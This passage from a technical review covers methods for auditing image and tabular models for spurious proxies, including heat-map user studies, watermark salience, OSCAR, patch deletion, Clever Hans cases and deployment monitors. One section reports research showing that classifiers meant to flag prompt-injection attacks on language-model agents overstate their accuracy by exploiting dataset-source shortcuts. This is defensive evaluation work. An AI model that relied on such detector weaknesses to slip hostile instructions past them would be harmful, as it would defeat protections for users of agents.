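The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the loss for one test image. If the test image had the signal and the model relied on it, more training images with the signal appeared near the top. But the auditor had to choose a test image with the signal to see this. A common quality check for these rankings counts how many of the top training images have the same class as the test image. This check was misleading because the count was higher for the spurious models.

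### The study with 200 participants

To find out how people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

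The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group's median rating for the spurious model fell below the middle of the scale without a warning. With one, only the participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the model. TCAV probably had an advantage because it scores a named concept, whereas heat map users have to spot the signal themselves.

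The explanations did have some effect on people who had not been warned. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Influential training images lowered the ratings of both models, so they made people more cautious in general but did not help them tell the models apart. Calling the methods ineffective is fair if success means rejecting a bad model. But if an audit only has to raise enough doubt to start an investigation, the results for SmoothGrad and TCAV are somewhat better than the paper's conclusion suggests.

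Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, however. Participants who had been warned but saw only predictions even gave the spurious model the higher rating. A quarter of the participants were also new to machine learning, so a team of specialists might do better.

### The missing comparison between two normal models

The user study is stronger evidence about unknown signals than the heat-map comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods, the similarity between the spurious and normal models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.42. Their scale classes this as weak similarity or just above it, so taken literally, the scores imply that the maps looked quite different.

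Interpreting these values requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are. If two normal models score 0.8, then 0.4 is a clear sign that something is wrong, but if they also score about 0.4, this measure detects no effect of the tag. The researchers had five models for each condition, so they could have calculated this baseline without any more training, but none of their measures compares two normal models. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) offers a general way to make this comparison. It averages the distance between the explanations that different versions of one architecture give for the same inputs, then subtracts the result from 1.

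Evidence from other models makes the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues more plausible. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports an SSIM of 0.270 between the SmoothGrad maps of two separately trained networks with the same architecture. The SmoothGrad maps of normal and spurious models had higher SSIMs, 0.39 for bone age and 0.41 for dogs, so retraining alone could account for their weak similarity. That study used different images and networks, though, so 0.270 can't serve as the missing baseline.

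The baseline also depends heavily on the method. In the same medical study, XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, reached 0.836. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), maps made with LIME had an average correlation of about 0.85 across ten training runs. Smoothing can raise the similarity without changing the models, as *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) found with two networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 photographs.

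Papers also differ on which SSIM values they call similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts two maps as similar only if they score at least 0.99, a threshold based on people's judgements of image pairs. By that standard, every pair of maps in the table above is different.

Guided backpropagation is a separate case because its maps scored 0.75 for bone age without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type are insensitive to the parameters of a network's higher layers. Maps that barely depend on those layers would look alike whether or not the model had learned the tag.

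### A trained classifier in place of the user

A heat map could also contain evidence of a proxy that people can't see. In a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human user with a classifier:

1. Train 100 models on images with an artefact in one class and 100 models on clean images, starting from different random weights.
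2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind.
3. Train a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it was spurious.
4. Test the classifier on explanations of new images from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers used two datasets: dSprites, which contains simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, which contains rendered objects. The artefact was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image.

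| Explanation | dSprites: square / stripe / noise | 3dshapes: square / stripe / noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map (integrated gradients) | 0.799 / 0.831 / 0.717 | 1.00 / 0.996 / 0.987 |
| Influential training images | 0.887 / 0.881 / 0.795 | 0.675 / 0.867 / 0.703 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.715 / 0.707 / 0.744 | 0.595 / 0.720 / 0.569 |

All the scores were above 0.5. With heat maps on 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that had no artefact and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could have used.

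The experiments also included an artificial heat-map method that produces only noise. Its divergence score was 0.512, about what guessing would give. Its score on the SSIM comparison for unknown signals was 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for an ideal method that always highlights the artefact when it should. The SSIM comparison is therefore a poor basis for judging real methods.

This result conflicts with that of Adebayo and colleagues, who found an SSIM below 0.00023 between two random images. Constants in the SSIM formula push the value towards 1 when the pixels vary little compared with their assumed range, so the two groups may have scaled their maps differently. Whatever the cause, an SSIM value is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same maps on the same scale.

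The proxy was unknown in the divergence experiments only in a limited sense, because the classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which relied on the same artefact it later had to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown proxy usually has one model and no labelled examples. Training the classifier on models that use a stripe and testing it on models that use a square would better match the auditor's problem.

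Only one of the two groups of models was trained on images containing the artefact, so the groups differed in exposure to it as well as in reliance on it. The classifier may have detected the exposure. Separating the two requires a third group of models, trained on images where the artefact is equally common in every class.

### Salience in the watermark study

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, included such a group. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 9,600 photographs and a translucent watermark. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the confounded setting, and on half of each in the balanced setting. A third set had no watermarks. For each setting, they trained 25 models, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

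A shift test confirmed that the confounded models had learned the proxy. Their AUC was 0.923 on data with the same imbalance and 0.790 on balanced data. The balanced models scored about the same on both (0.887 and 0.886).

Clark and colleagues then made two versions of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed five kinds of heat map. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, whether the models came from the confounded, balanced or no-watermark setting.

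Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the model came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. Models that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance. The ratio showed the same jump when the watermark appeared even for an edge-detection filter, which has no access to any model.

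The researchers attribute this pattern to salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the image. To test this, they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The images contained the same information, and newly trained models were about as accurate as before. But with GradientSHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. The same happened with integrated gradients for models that had seen watermarks in training.

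This may be because integrated gradients multiply by the feature's value when they start from zero, as in the audit of graph networks. A bright watermark is then multiplied by a large value under the usual coding and a small one under the reversed coding. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance after the reversal, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

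A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. For four of the five methods, the importance of lightness rose in brighter test images and fell in darker ones, largely regardless of what the models had learned. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered images only when brightness had been a clue to the class in training.

Salience would explain both kinds of error that Adebayo and colleagues found. A tag has sharp edges, so it appears even in the maps of models that do not use it. A blur removes edges, so it does not appear in the maps even when the model depends on it. Averaging heat maps over a dataset would not solve the problem, because the watermark raised the ratio across the whole test set.

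Several details limit the result. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the default settings of each method. A watermark can also affect a model trained without watermarks. The AUC of these models fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had watermarks, so some of the importance that the methods assigned to the watermark may reflect a real effect on the models' output. The difference between confounded and balanced models was small, but it was consistent and statistically significant for every method. A classifier trained on thousands of maps might detect such a difference even if no person could see it, which would reconcile this study with the divergence scores.

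Computing the importance ratio requires the watermark's position, so the auditor must already know the proxy. The ratio can be used to evaluate heat maps, but not to search for an unknown proxy.

### Testing a suspected attribute over a whole dataset

Comparing several models on the same images can reduce the effect of salience. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) does this with OSCAR, a method that also turns single-image maps into a score for a whole dataset. OSCAR compares the model under audit with two others. One predicts the same label but is trained on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced across labels. The other predicts the attribute itself.

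1. Make a heat map from each of the three models for every test image.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions in each map by average importance.
3. Take the median rank of each region across all the images, which gives one profile per model.
4. Use the balanced model's profile to predict the other two profiles, and keep the prediction errors $e_{\text{audited}}$ and $e_{\text{attribute}}$.
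5. Calculate the partial correlation, $\rho = \mathrm{Corr}(e_{\text{audited}}, e_{\text{attribute}})$.

A high correlation means that the audited model relies more than the balanced model on regions that help predict the attribute. Regions that stand out equally in all three models contribute little, because step 4 removes what can be predicted from the balanced model's profile.

The researchers tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the proxy. In the audited model's 10,000 training images, only 25 of the blond people were men and only 25 of the non-blond people were women. The partial correlation was 0.96 for one network architecture and 0.85 for another. The correlation was 0.91 and 0.79 for chest radiographs with sex as the proxy, and 0.89 for brain scans.

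To check whether models that didn't rely on the proxy would score lower, the researchers raised the share of exceptions to the pattern to 40% of the training images. The partial correlation fell below zero for faces and to around zero for chest radiographs, while accuracy for the worst-affected group rose. A linear probe could not detect this change in the face models. With one architecture, it predicted gender with an AUC of 0.982 from the audited model's activations and 0.972 from the balanced model's.

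Achara and colleagues also intervened on the models, reducing the weight of the regions that OSCAR linked to the attribute and increasing the weight of those it linked to the task. For one face model, this raised accuracy in the worst-affected group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they applied the same weights in the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21.1%. The difference is good evidence that the regions mattered to that model. For chest radiographs, the same intervention raised accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one architecture and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other.

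OSCAR's p-values are less trustworthy than these experiments. OSCAR calculates them by shuffling the regions as if each were independent, but neighbouring regions in a smooth heat map have similar values, so chance correlations probably look too significant.

OSCAR can test whether a model uses an attribute such as sex as a proxy, even when the auditor doesn't know where the proxy appears in the image or can't see it. But the auditor must already suspect that particular attribute, have labels for it, and train two extra models. The images must also be aligned, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the face or body each time.

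### Removing patches from a vision transformer

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026), the auditor instead marks the core feature and treats everything else as suspect. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches, called tokens, and can process any number of them, so the auditor can simply delete a patch. Other methods usually hide part of an image by painting it grey or blurring it, and the model may react to the grey or the blur itself.

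For an image that the model classifies correctly, the method deletes each of 196 patches in turn and records the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class:

$$\delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original confidence and $\hat y_{-k}$ is the confidence without patch $k$. This measures reliance by changing the input, so a patch can't score high merely because it is bright. Two indices then compare the patches outside a box around the object with those inside it. One divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means the model relies more on something outside the box.

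In an invented example, the average influence is 0.002 outside the box and 0.004 inside, so the first index is 0.5 and raises no concern. But if one patch outside the box contains a watermark and has an influence of 0.08, while the most influential patch inside has 0.05, the second index is 1.6. The second index can therefore detect a small proxy that has little effect on the average.

Kang and colleagues applied the indices to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that models with the same architecture could differ substantially in how much they relied on features outside the box, depending on how they were trained. In some classes, many images scored high across several models. Common sources of the high scores included watermarks and background objects.

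Of these methods, this one is the closest to a search for an unknown proxy, because the auditor doesn't have to name or suspect one in advance. However, someone must draw a box or outline around the object in every image, and the result depends on whether it separates core features from proxies. A watermark printed across a dog would count as part of the dog, and a second object of the correct class outside the box would count as a proxy. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* acknowledges in its conclusion that the scores have not been validated against known spurious correlations.

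Deleting one patch at a time also has the weakness that LOCO and conditional permutation importance have when a table contains copies of a proxy. If a model can detect a blurred background from any of a hundred patches, deleting one barely changes its confidence, and both indices stay low. Deleting the whole background could reveal the reliance, but would also remove any context that the model legitimately uses.

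## Evidence from models and datasets meant for real use

When nobody has planted a proxy, there is no known answer to check an audit against, and someone has to notice a first sign that the model is using the wrong feature. In the cases below, that sign sometimes came from an importance method, but more often from outside data or knowledge of the subject.

### Clever Hans predictors

People long believed that a horse named Clever Hans could count, but he was actually reading cues from the people around him. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small image patches, and had excellent test accuracy.

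The researchers made heat maps for this classifier and for a neural network that did the same task. On some horse photographs, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

They then altered some pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision considerably but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's prediction from car to horse. These tests show directly that the classifier relies on the tag, whereas the earlier watermark experiments showed that a heat map can highlight a tag the model ignores. They don't show how much accuracy the classifier would lose in use.

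Going through heat maps one by one takes a long time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a partly automatic method called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Make a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Group the maps by similarity with a clustering algorithm.
3. Look for classes whose maps fall into clearly separate groups, which suggests that the model uses several strategies.
4. Have a person inspect examples from each group.

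For horses, the Fisher-vector classifier's maps formed four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The method also exposed a proxy in the neural network, which recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added at the borders to make photographs square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this.

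Grouping can reveal a feature that matters in only a few pictures, which the averages used in most global scores can hide. In a hypothetical dataset, a tag has an importance of 0.5 in the fifth of horse pictures that contain it and zero elsewhere. Its average importance is 0.1 over the horse pictures and, if one picture in twenty shows a horse, 0.005 over the whole dataset. An auditor reading down a global ranking would probably never reach the tag.

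### Pneumonia models across hospitals

In the pneumonia study, the first sign of proxy reliance came from outside data. Zech and colleagues trained three networks, one on data from both hospitals and one on data from each hospital alone. The table gives their AUCs.

| Training films | New films from the training hospitals | The other large hospital | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
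| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the largest drop in score in Indiana, but its score there, 0.815, was still the highest. A large drop shows that the internal score was misleading, but it doesn't show that another model would do better, so models should be compared by their outside scores. Those scores are uncertain here because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

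Outside data also differ from the training data in ways other than the suspected proxy. Curators labelled the Indiana films by hand from the radiologists' reports. The NIH labels came from a rule-based program, and the Mount Sinai labels came from a text classifier trained on a few hundred reports. Different labelling could therefore explain some of the drop. The cohorts with engineered pneumonia rates are better evidence about the proxy, because only the rates differed between them.

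A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. This shows that the proxy was easy to extract, but not that the pneumonia model used it. The simplest warning came from counting the labels, which shows that pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. But Zech and colleagues did not test ranking films by hospital alone until outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

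### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and found that the models failed in new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had gathered the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. In the extreme case, all positive radiographs come from one source and all negative ones from another, so a model can predict the label from any feature that identifies the source.

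DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data don't guarantee that a model uses medically relevant signs. A model that recognises chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, for example, could do well at every hospital.

Later work looked for proxies in the datasets themselves. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative films, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists. They found none of the tested shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets could contain others.

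*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and adds that collecting more data does not necessarily help.

A drop in accuracy doesn't always point to a proxy either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data. The model's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.76 on the first set. The second set ran almost a year longer, so the drop could reflect changes in the patients or the disease rather than a failing proxy.

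### The cases that get published

Researchers have found similar failures outside imaging. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes neural networks that predict how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. Control calculations and explanation methods showed that the networks relied largely on memorised drug molecules, which works because similar molecules often bind to the same proteins. Researchers had earlier concluded from the networks' accuracy that they had learned how the drug and protein interact. In genetics, *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* reports that programs meant to identify harmful mutations had learned to recognise the genes in which such mutations occur. The usual precaution of keeping similar sequences out of the test set doesn't address this problem.

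The drug-design paper notes that researchers have often identified Clever Hans effects only in retrospect. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, lists examples from many fields, including medical imaging and language models. Such a list includes only cases that somebody found, so it can't be used to estimate how often audits miss a proxy. It probably also over-represents proxies that are easy to recognise and name, such as a tag or a hospital. A model that relies slightly on twenty obscure columns is unlikely to become a famous example. Audits that find nothing also give researchers little to publish, whether the model was sound or the audit missed the proxy.

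### A transformation that leaves the answer unchanged

Tanaka and colleagues did not have to collect new data for their algorithm-selection study, because they knew how to change a test problem without changing the right answer. They stretched its values without reordering them, which does not affect which of the two optimisation algorithms does better. The procedure, which they call the Rubber Ruler Test, has four steps:

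1. Train the model on 100 versions of each of 24 standard mathematical functions, and set aside ten other versions of each.
2. For each of these 240 test problems, draw a random increasing curve and use it to stretch the function's values.
3. Run both algorithms on the stretched problems and recompute the numerical summaries that the model receives.
4. Compare the model's $R^2$ on the original and the stretched problems.

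With the values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the curve is

$$\psi(t) = \frac{\int_0^t e^{s(u)}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{s(u)}\,du},$$

where $s$ is a random smooth function. Since $e^{s(u)}$ is always positive, $\psi$ always rises and the order stays the same.

The stretching changed 23 of the 59 summaries and left the algorithms' relative performance identical on all 240 problems. The fall in $R^2$ from 0.85 to 0.23 must therefore come from the model's use of those 23 summaries. It had the other 36 as well, and a model given only those scored 0.45 on both sets. Four further draws of random curves gave the full model between −0.04 and 0.13, so 0.23 was a comparatively mild result. (A negative $R^2$ is worse than always predicting the average.)

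This discovery did not involve importance scores. An importance ranking could have shown that the model used some of the 23 summaries, but the auditor would still have needed to know how the algorithms work to see why that was a problem.

Deleting a flagged feature isn't always the best remedy. Computing the summaries from ranks instead of values gave an $R^2$ of 0.66 on both sets. Adding these rank-based summaries to the original ones did not help, because the model still relied on information that stretching changes. But when the researchers also added stretched problems to the training data, the model with both kinds of summary reached 0.69 on new stretched problems. The original summaries apparently mix useful and misleading information, and varied training data helped the model use the useful part.

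The test covers only one kind of shift. When the researchers held out whole functions instead of versions of known ones, the median $R^2$ was −0.16 or lower in every condition. The comparison between 0.23 and 0.45 is also inconclusive when the uncertainty estimate accounts for which functions were chosen.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Language-model agents read emails, web pages and other text that may contain instructions from an attacker. Developers therefore train classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, usually on several public datasets combined. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as input. He combined 18 datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. A classifier that can tell which dataset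 a prompt came from can therefore label many prompts correctly from that alone.

A random split puts prompts from every dataset into both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a classifier on all datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUC with the AUC from ordinary cross-validation.

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leaving out one dataset |
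| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Llama, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% for one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% for another.

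Reliance on dataset identity is one likely cause, but a held-out dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the training data lack. These would be harder to classify even without reliance on a proxy. The AUC also pools scores from classifiers trained on different data. If those scores are on different scales, the AUC can fall even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Fomin does find that the best cut-off varies widely between held-out datasets.

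To find the features responsible, he used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. A linear classifier on these features gives feature $j$ the weight $w_j$. Retraining without dataset $i$ gives it the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$, and the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

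Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8. The weight falls to 0.1 if a collection of company emails is removed, but stays above 0.7 if any other dataset is removed instead. The feature's retention is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so its weight depends mostly on the emails. A negative retention means the weight changes sign when the dataset is removed.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were clearly more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing activity on the two classes would not have flagged them.

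Low retention is a reason to suspect a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature is a proxy. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that genuinely detects that attack will also lose its weight when the dataset is left out. The retraining studies also showed that correlated features can exchange weight whenever a model is retrained. Taking the lowest of many ratios selects the most extreme exchange.

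Fomin also tested whether the shortcuts explained the gap. Removing all 14 on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, which he attributes to other features that carry the same information, so he doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source seems to overlap with information about the attack, which would make it hard to remove one without the other.

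### Auditing a dataset before training

G-AUDIT scores the recorded attributes of a dataset before anyone trains the model it is meant for. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, calculate two numbers for each attribute $A$, such as the year or the clinic:

- **Utility** is the mutual information between the attribute and the label $Y$, or how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$: $\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$.
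- **Detectability** is the mutual information between the attribute and a prediction $\hat A$ of it. To obtain $\hat A$, one trains a separate network to predict the attribute from the input, for instance from the image.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it is correlated with the label and the network can detect it in the image. For example, a clinic with many cancer patients is a useful clue only if the network can recognise the clinic's images. If the disease affects the image, a network might also predict the clinic from the disease. In that case, the researchers train separate clinic predictors for healthy and sick patients, so that differences in the label can't help identify the clinic.

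They applied the method to the 25,331 skin-lesion images of ISIC 2019, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original size probably indicates the camera or the clinic. The networks could predict that size even though the researchers had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions.

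A utility of 0.05 is small but not negligible. A yes-or-no attribute has about this utility if it matches a yes-or-no label with equal classes 63% of the time. To see how much harm a given utility could cause, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and trained a model each time. They then tested each model on images where the mark had the opposite relation to the label. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

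The researchers call this an approximate upper bound. It is deliberately pessimistic because the mark is perfectly detectable and its relation to the label reverses completely. But it comes from one kind of model, so another kind could lose more.

G-AUDIT can therefore show that a shortcut is available and roughly how much performance a model could lose by using it. It can't show whether a particular model will use the shortcut, because that also depends on the model's design and training. G-AUDIT also gives high scores to useful core features, so someone who knows the subject must still judge each attribute.

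The method from Drenkow and colleagues is also limited to the attributes that a dataset records. They suggest that it would have automatically found proxies that researchers discovered by hand, such as chest drains in radiographs, but this is true only if the dataset records which patients had a drain. The method is more useful for widening a search beyond age, sex and race. In medical notes, for example, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks involving stigmatising language. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were indicators of missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

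### Monitoring attributions after deployment

Once a model is in use, its owner can recompute importance scores on incoming data and compare them with the scores from training. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a commercial monitor of this kind, which closed to new customers in July 2026. Let $a(f)$ be a feature's importance in training, $f_1, f_2, \dots$ the features in their training order, and $f'_1, f'_2, \dots$ the same features in their order on live data. The monitor calculates

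$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

and raises an alert below 0.90. In the documentation's example, a college admissions model has training importances of 0.70 for test score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. On live data the order reverses, and the result is 0.69. If the order stays the same, the result is exactly 1.

Such a monitor can miss a failing proxy. In the worked hospital example, mean absolute SHAP stayed the same when test counts became independent of illness and of the blood measurement. The monitor's score would therefore be a perfect 1, even though the model's error was much larger.

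A more sensitive monitor might detect that the two measurements no longer correlate. But if the count keeps its relation to the blood measurement and only stops adding information about illness, the inputs look exactly as they did in training, and no monitor that uses only the inputs and the model can detect the rise in error.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, train a classifier to tell the Shapley values of new cases from those of validation cases. If the classifier does no better than chance, the method reports no shift. In one simulation, the correlation between two features changed from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each feature separately detected no shift, but the Shapley values differed clearly because the model used the product of the two features. The method did not flag a shift in a feature that the model didn't use. The paper acknowledges that the method can't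 detect a change in the relation between the features and the label, because that requires new labels.

Advertising systems get labels quickly because they soon observe whether people click. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that uses clicks to detect a problem and importance scores to locate it. An alarm goes off when the predicted number of clicks differs too much from the observed number. The system then compares each feature's importance before and during the problem and gives engineers the 30 features whose importance changed most.

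Across 11 test cases, most of them simulated, these lists contained 15 of 22 corrupted features. A simpler method based on correlations found 7 of 20 in the ten cases where it applied. In these tests, broken data pipelines altered the features' values. A proxy whose values look normal but no longer predict the label would set off the alarm but might not appear on the list.

### Shift tests compared with importance audits

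Both shift tests and importance audits come in several forms, which make different demands on the auditor.

| Method | Must the auditor name a suspect? | Data needed | What a bad result shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance audit | No, but someone must recognise it in the ranking | Existing data, with labels for loss-based scores | The score attributes importance to a feature that should not matter |
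| Altering the suspect in existing cases | Yes | Existing data, with labels only for measuring accuracy | The model relies on the suspect |
| Testing at another site | No | New data with labels | Something that differs between the sites affects accuracy |
| Leaving out one source | No, but the data must record the source | Existing data with labels | The usual test overstates accuracy on new sources |

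Only the second method both shows that the model relies on a proxy and identifies the proxy. It also takes the least work when the auditor can edit the suspected proxy directly, as with the tag on the horse photographs. Editing a hospital's identity out of a radiograph is much harder, because most regions of the film reveal it. The auditor may then need films from another hospital, which someone has to label.

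A model that keeps its accuracy at a second hospital works there, but it may still fail at a third that differs in another way. If no suspicious feature ranks near the top of an importance audit, the model may still rely on a proxy that is spread across several columns or that nobody has recognised. A developer can also deliberately build a model that produces misleading importance scores.

Importance audits and shift tests work best in sequence, because an audit can identify a possible proxy feature for a shift test to check. Lapuschkin and colleagues first used heat maps to find the tag, then altered pictures to test it. When a shift test comes first, as with the pneumonia models, an importance audit can help explain a drop in performance that has many possible causes.
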